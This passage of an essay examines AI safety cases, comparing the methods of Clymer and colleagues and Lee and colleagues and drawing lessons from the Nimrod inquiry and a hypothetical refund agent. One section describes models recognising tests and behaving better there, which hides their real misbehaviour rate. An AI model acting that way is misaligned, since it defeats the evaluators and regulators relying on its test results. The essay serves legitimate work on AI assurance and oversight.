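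They also criticise a published template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The refund agent's safety case would have the same fault if the shop listed its 3,000 results under the claim without stating the assumption that future requests will resemble past ones, because a reader would then have no stated assumption to question.

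AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing out that dangerous industries already use them. Feakins and colleagues' most important criticism is that this justification fails if the researchers don't also adopt those industries' methods, and that an AI company could then gain some of the trust people have in aviation without doing the work that earned it. Feakins and colleagues don't accuse anyone of intending this, and they accept that the testing itself is rigorous.

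The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers know which design decisions make an engine safe, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out. A record of careful decisions is weak evidence if nobody knows how those decisions affected the model. Assurance therefore has to rely more on tests for AI than it does for aircraft, so flaws in the tests matter more.

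### Two methods compared

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an influential early proposal, is among the works that Feakins and colleagues criticise. Under its method, developers first define the whole system and the decision to be made, then list unacceptable outcomes. Next, they justify their assumptions about the setting and divide the system into parts. They assess the risk from each part alone, then the risk from the parts acting together.

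The proposal includes four kinds of argument. If the refund agent could do serious damage, they would be:

- inability: the agent could not do the damage even without restrictions
- control: it could, but the payment software would stop it
- trustworthiness: it could get past the software, but it reliably behaves as intended
- deference: a trustworthy AI adviser judges the agent to be safe

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more powerful. They rated 16 examples of such arguments on how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be and how well they would work for very powerful AI. None got the top rating on all three.

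The 2026 method of Lee and colleagues is more like a construction kit, with types of claim, argument and evidence that people can combine.

| | Clymer and colleagues (2024) | Lee and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Catastrophes | Any AI system in a stated context, such as one that evaluates government tenders |
| Main contribution | Four kinds of argument for safety | Reusable templates for whole safety cases |
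| Changes after approval | Auditors monitor the system, and regulators withdraw approval if the case no longer holds | Software updates the case after each round of design or testing |
| Outside checks | Independent experts write an opposing case | Government bodies or accredited third parties validate the case, and a registry stores it |

The later method is better suited to products that change every few weeks. It also covers the common case where nobody can say what the right answer is, and developers argue instead that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. But the shop may never have measured how often its employees pay forbidden refunds. Even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than they do, a trick that works on it may work every time, while employees would soon get suspicious. Templates also make it easier to fill in a safety case without thinking, which was the problem with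 the Nimrod's safety case.

The earlier method deals more directly with confirmation bias. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that regulators hear both sides as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about the history, but since Haddon-Cave was proposing a new name and focus for a single document, the ministry's decision is only weak evidence against adding a second document by people who want to prove the first one wrong.

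Both sides also need a way to decide how much risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a set period of deployment, after which the developer must apply again. That limit would have to account for the number of companies and deployment periods. If five companies each went through four such periods a year, the total risk could be about 2% a year.

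Feakins and colleagues prefer a principle from British regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, developers may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest this helps with human extinction, where the harm seems infinite. It doesn't help much if the harm really is infinite, because no cost would then be disproportionate, so someone would still have to put a finite value on the harm.

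### Why a good test result may not carry over

An AI system can pass honest, demanding tests and still be unsafe in real use. Conditions may differ from those in the tests, as they do when a driverless car is used in a new city. Clymer and colleagues also warn of rare inputs that make a model behave disastrously. If one input in a million has this effect, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of including such an input, but ten million real uses will include about ten.

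A third reason, which applies to AI but not to aircraft, is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

Suppose a model recognises a share w of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at rate q when it doesn't suspect a test, then

measured rate = (1 − w) × q.

If the measured rate is 1% and the model recognises four in five tests as tests, its rate in real use could be 5%. If the refund agent recognised 90% of its 3,000 tests, only 300 would count, and the shop could no longer rule out one forbidden refund in every 100 requests. The shop doesn't know what share of the tests the agent recognises, so it would do better to make the tests indistinguishable from real requests, or to monitor real requests.

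### Five marks of justified confidence

These failures suggest five things to look for before trusting a safety case. The table applies them to the Nimrod and to the refund agent.

| Mark | How the Nimrod's case fell short | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the setting in question | People relied on 30 years of flying, much of it before the permanent refuelling equipment | Try the agent on live requests, with an employee approving each refund |
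| A stated way to be proved wrong | A hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod in 2004, and people did not take it as the warning it was | Reject the claim if five of any 1,000 checked refunds turn out to be forbidden |
| Independent checking | QinetiQ signed without reading the reports | Pay outsiders for every trick they find |
| Monitoring after release | Very few people at the aircraft's base knew the case existed | Check refunds every day, and test again whenever the model changes |
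| Power to withdraw approval | The Nimrod's own project team signed off its case | Let someone who gains nothing from the agent switch it off |

The shop's limit of five is fair but still strict enough to be useful. If the agent does pay one forbidden refund per 1,000 requests, it will reach five in a given 1,000 less than 1% of the time. But at 20 checks a day, the shop would need 50 days to check 1,000 refunds. How long a false claim can go undetected therefore depends on how many refunds the shop checks each day.

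People who are independent of a system may not know it well. Haddon-Cave wanted people inside the armed forces to write the safety cases because outside consultants knew too little about the aircraft. It makes sense for insiders to write the case and for outsiders to look for flaws in it, with access to everything the insiders know.

No single mark of good safety evidence is enough. For example, Waymo's injury data come from city streets, which is the right setting for judging its cars there, but the data could not have justified its first driverless rides on those streets because they did not yet exist.

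### What audit laws can add

Audit laws such as Illinois SB 315 deal mainly with the third mark, independent checking. California's auditor registry concerns who does the checking. A registry could help buyers and regulators avoid unqualified auditors. But QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, had the expertise and the formal role, so it would probably have qualified for any reasonable registry. A registry would discourage auditors from signing what they haven't read, as QinetiQ did, only if they could be removed from it for doing so.

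What the law requires auditors to examine matters even more. Haddon-Cave cites evidence to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An AI auditor who checks only whether a company has followed its own safety framework could make the same mistake and give a clean report to a company that follows a weak framework perfectly.

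A yearly audit could describe a model that customers no longer use. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may also fear losing the next contract. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund competent outside teams to look for faults, which would reduce this pressure.

An audit law also needs to specify what happens after a bad result. If it requires only that the audit take place, a company can pay for one, disagree with the findings and keep deploying the model. The White House Accord has no penalties, but a law could let a regulator suspend a model after a damning report. An audit could then directly change where the model can be deployed.
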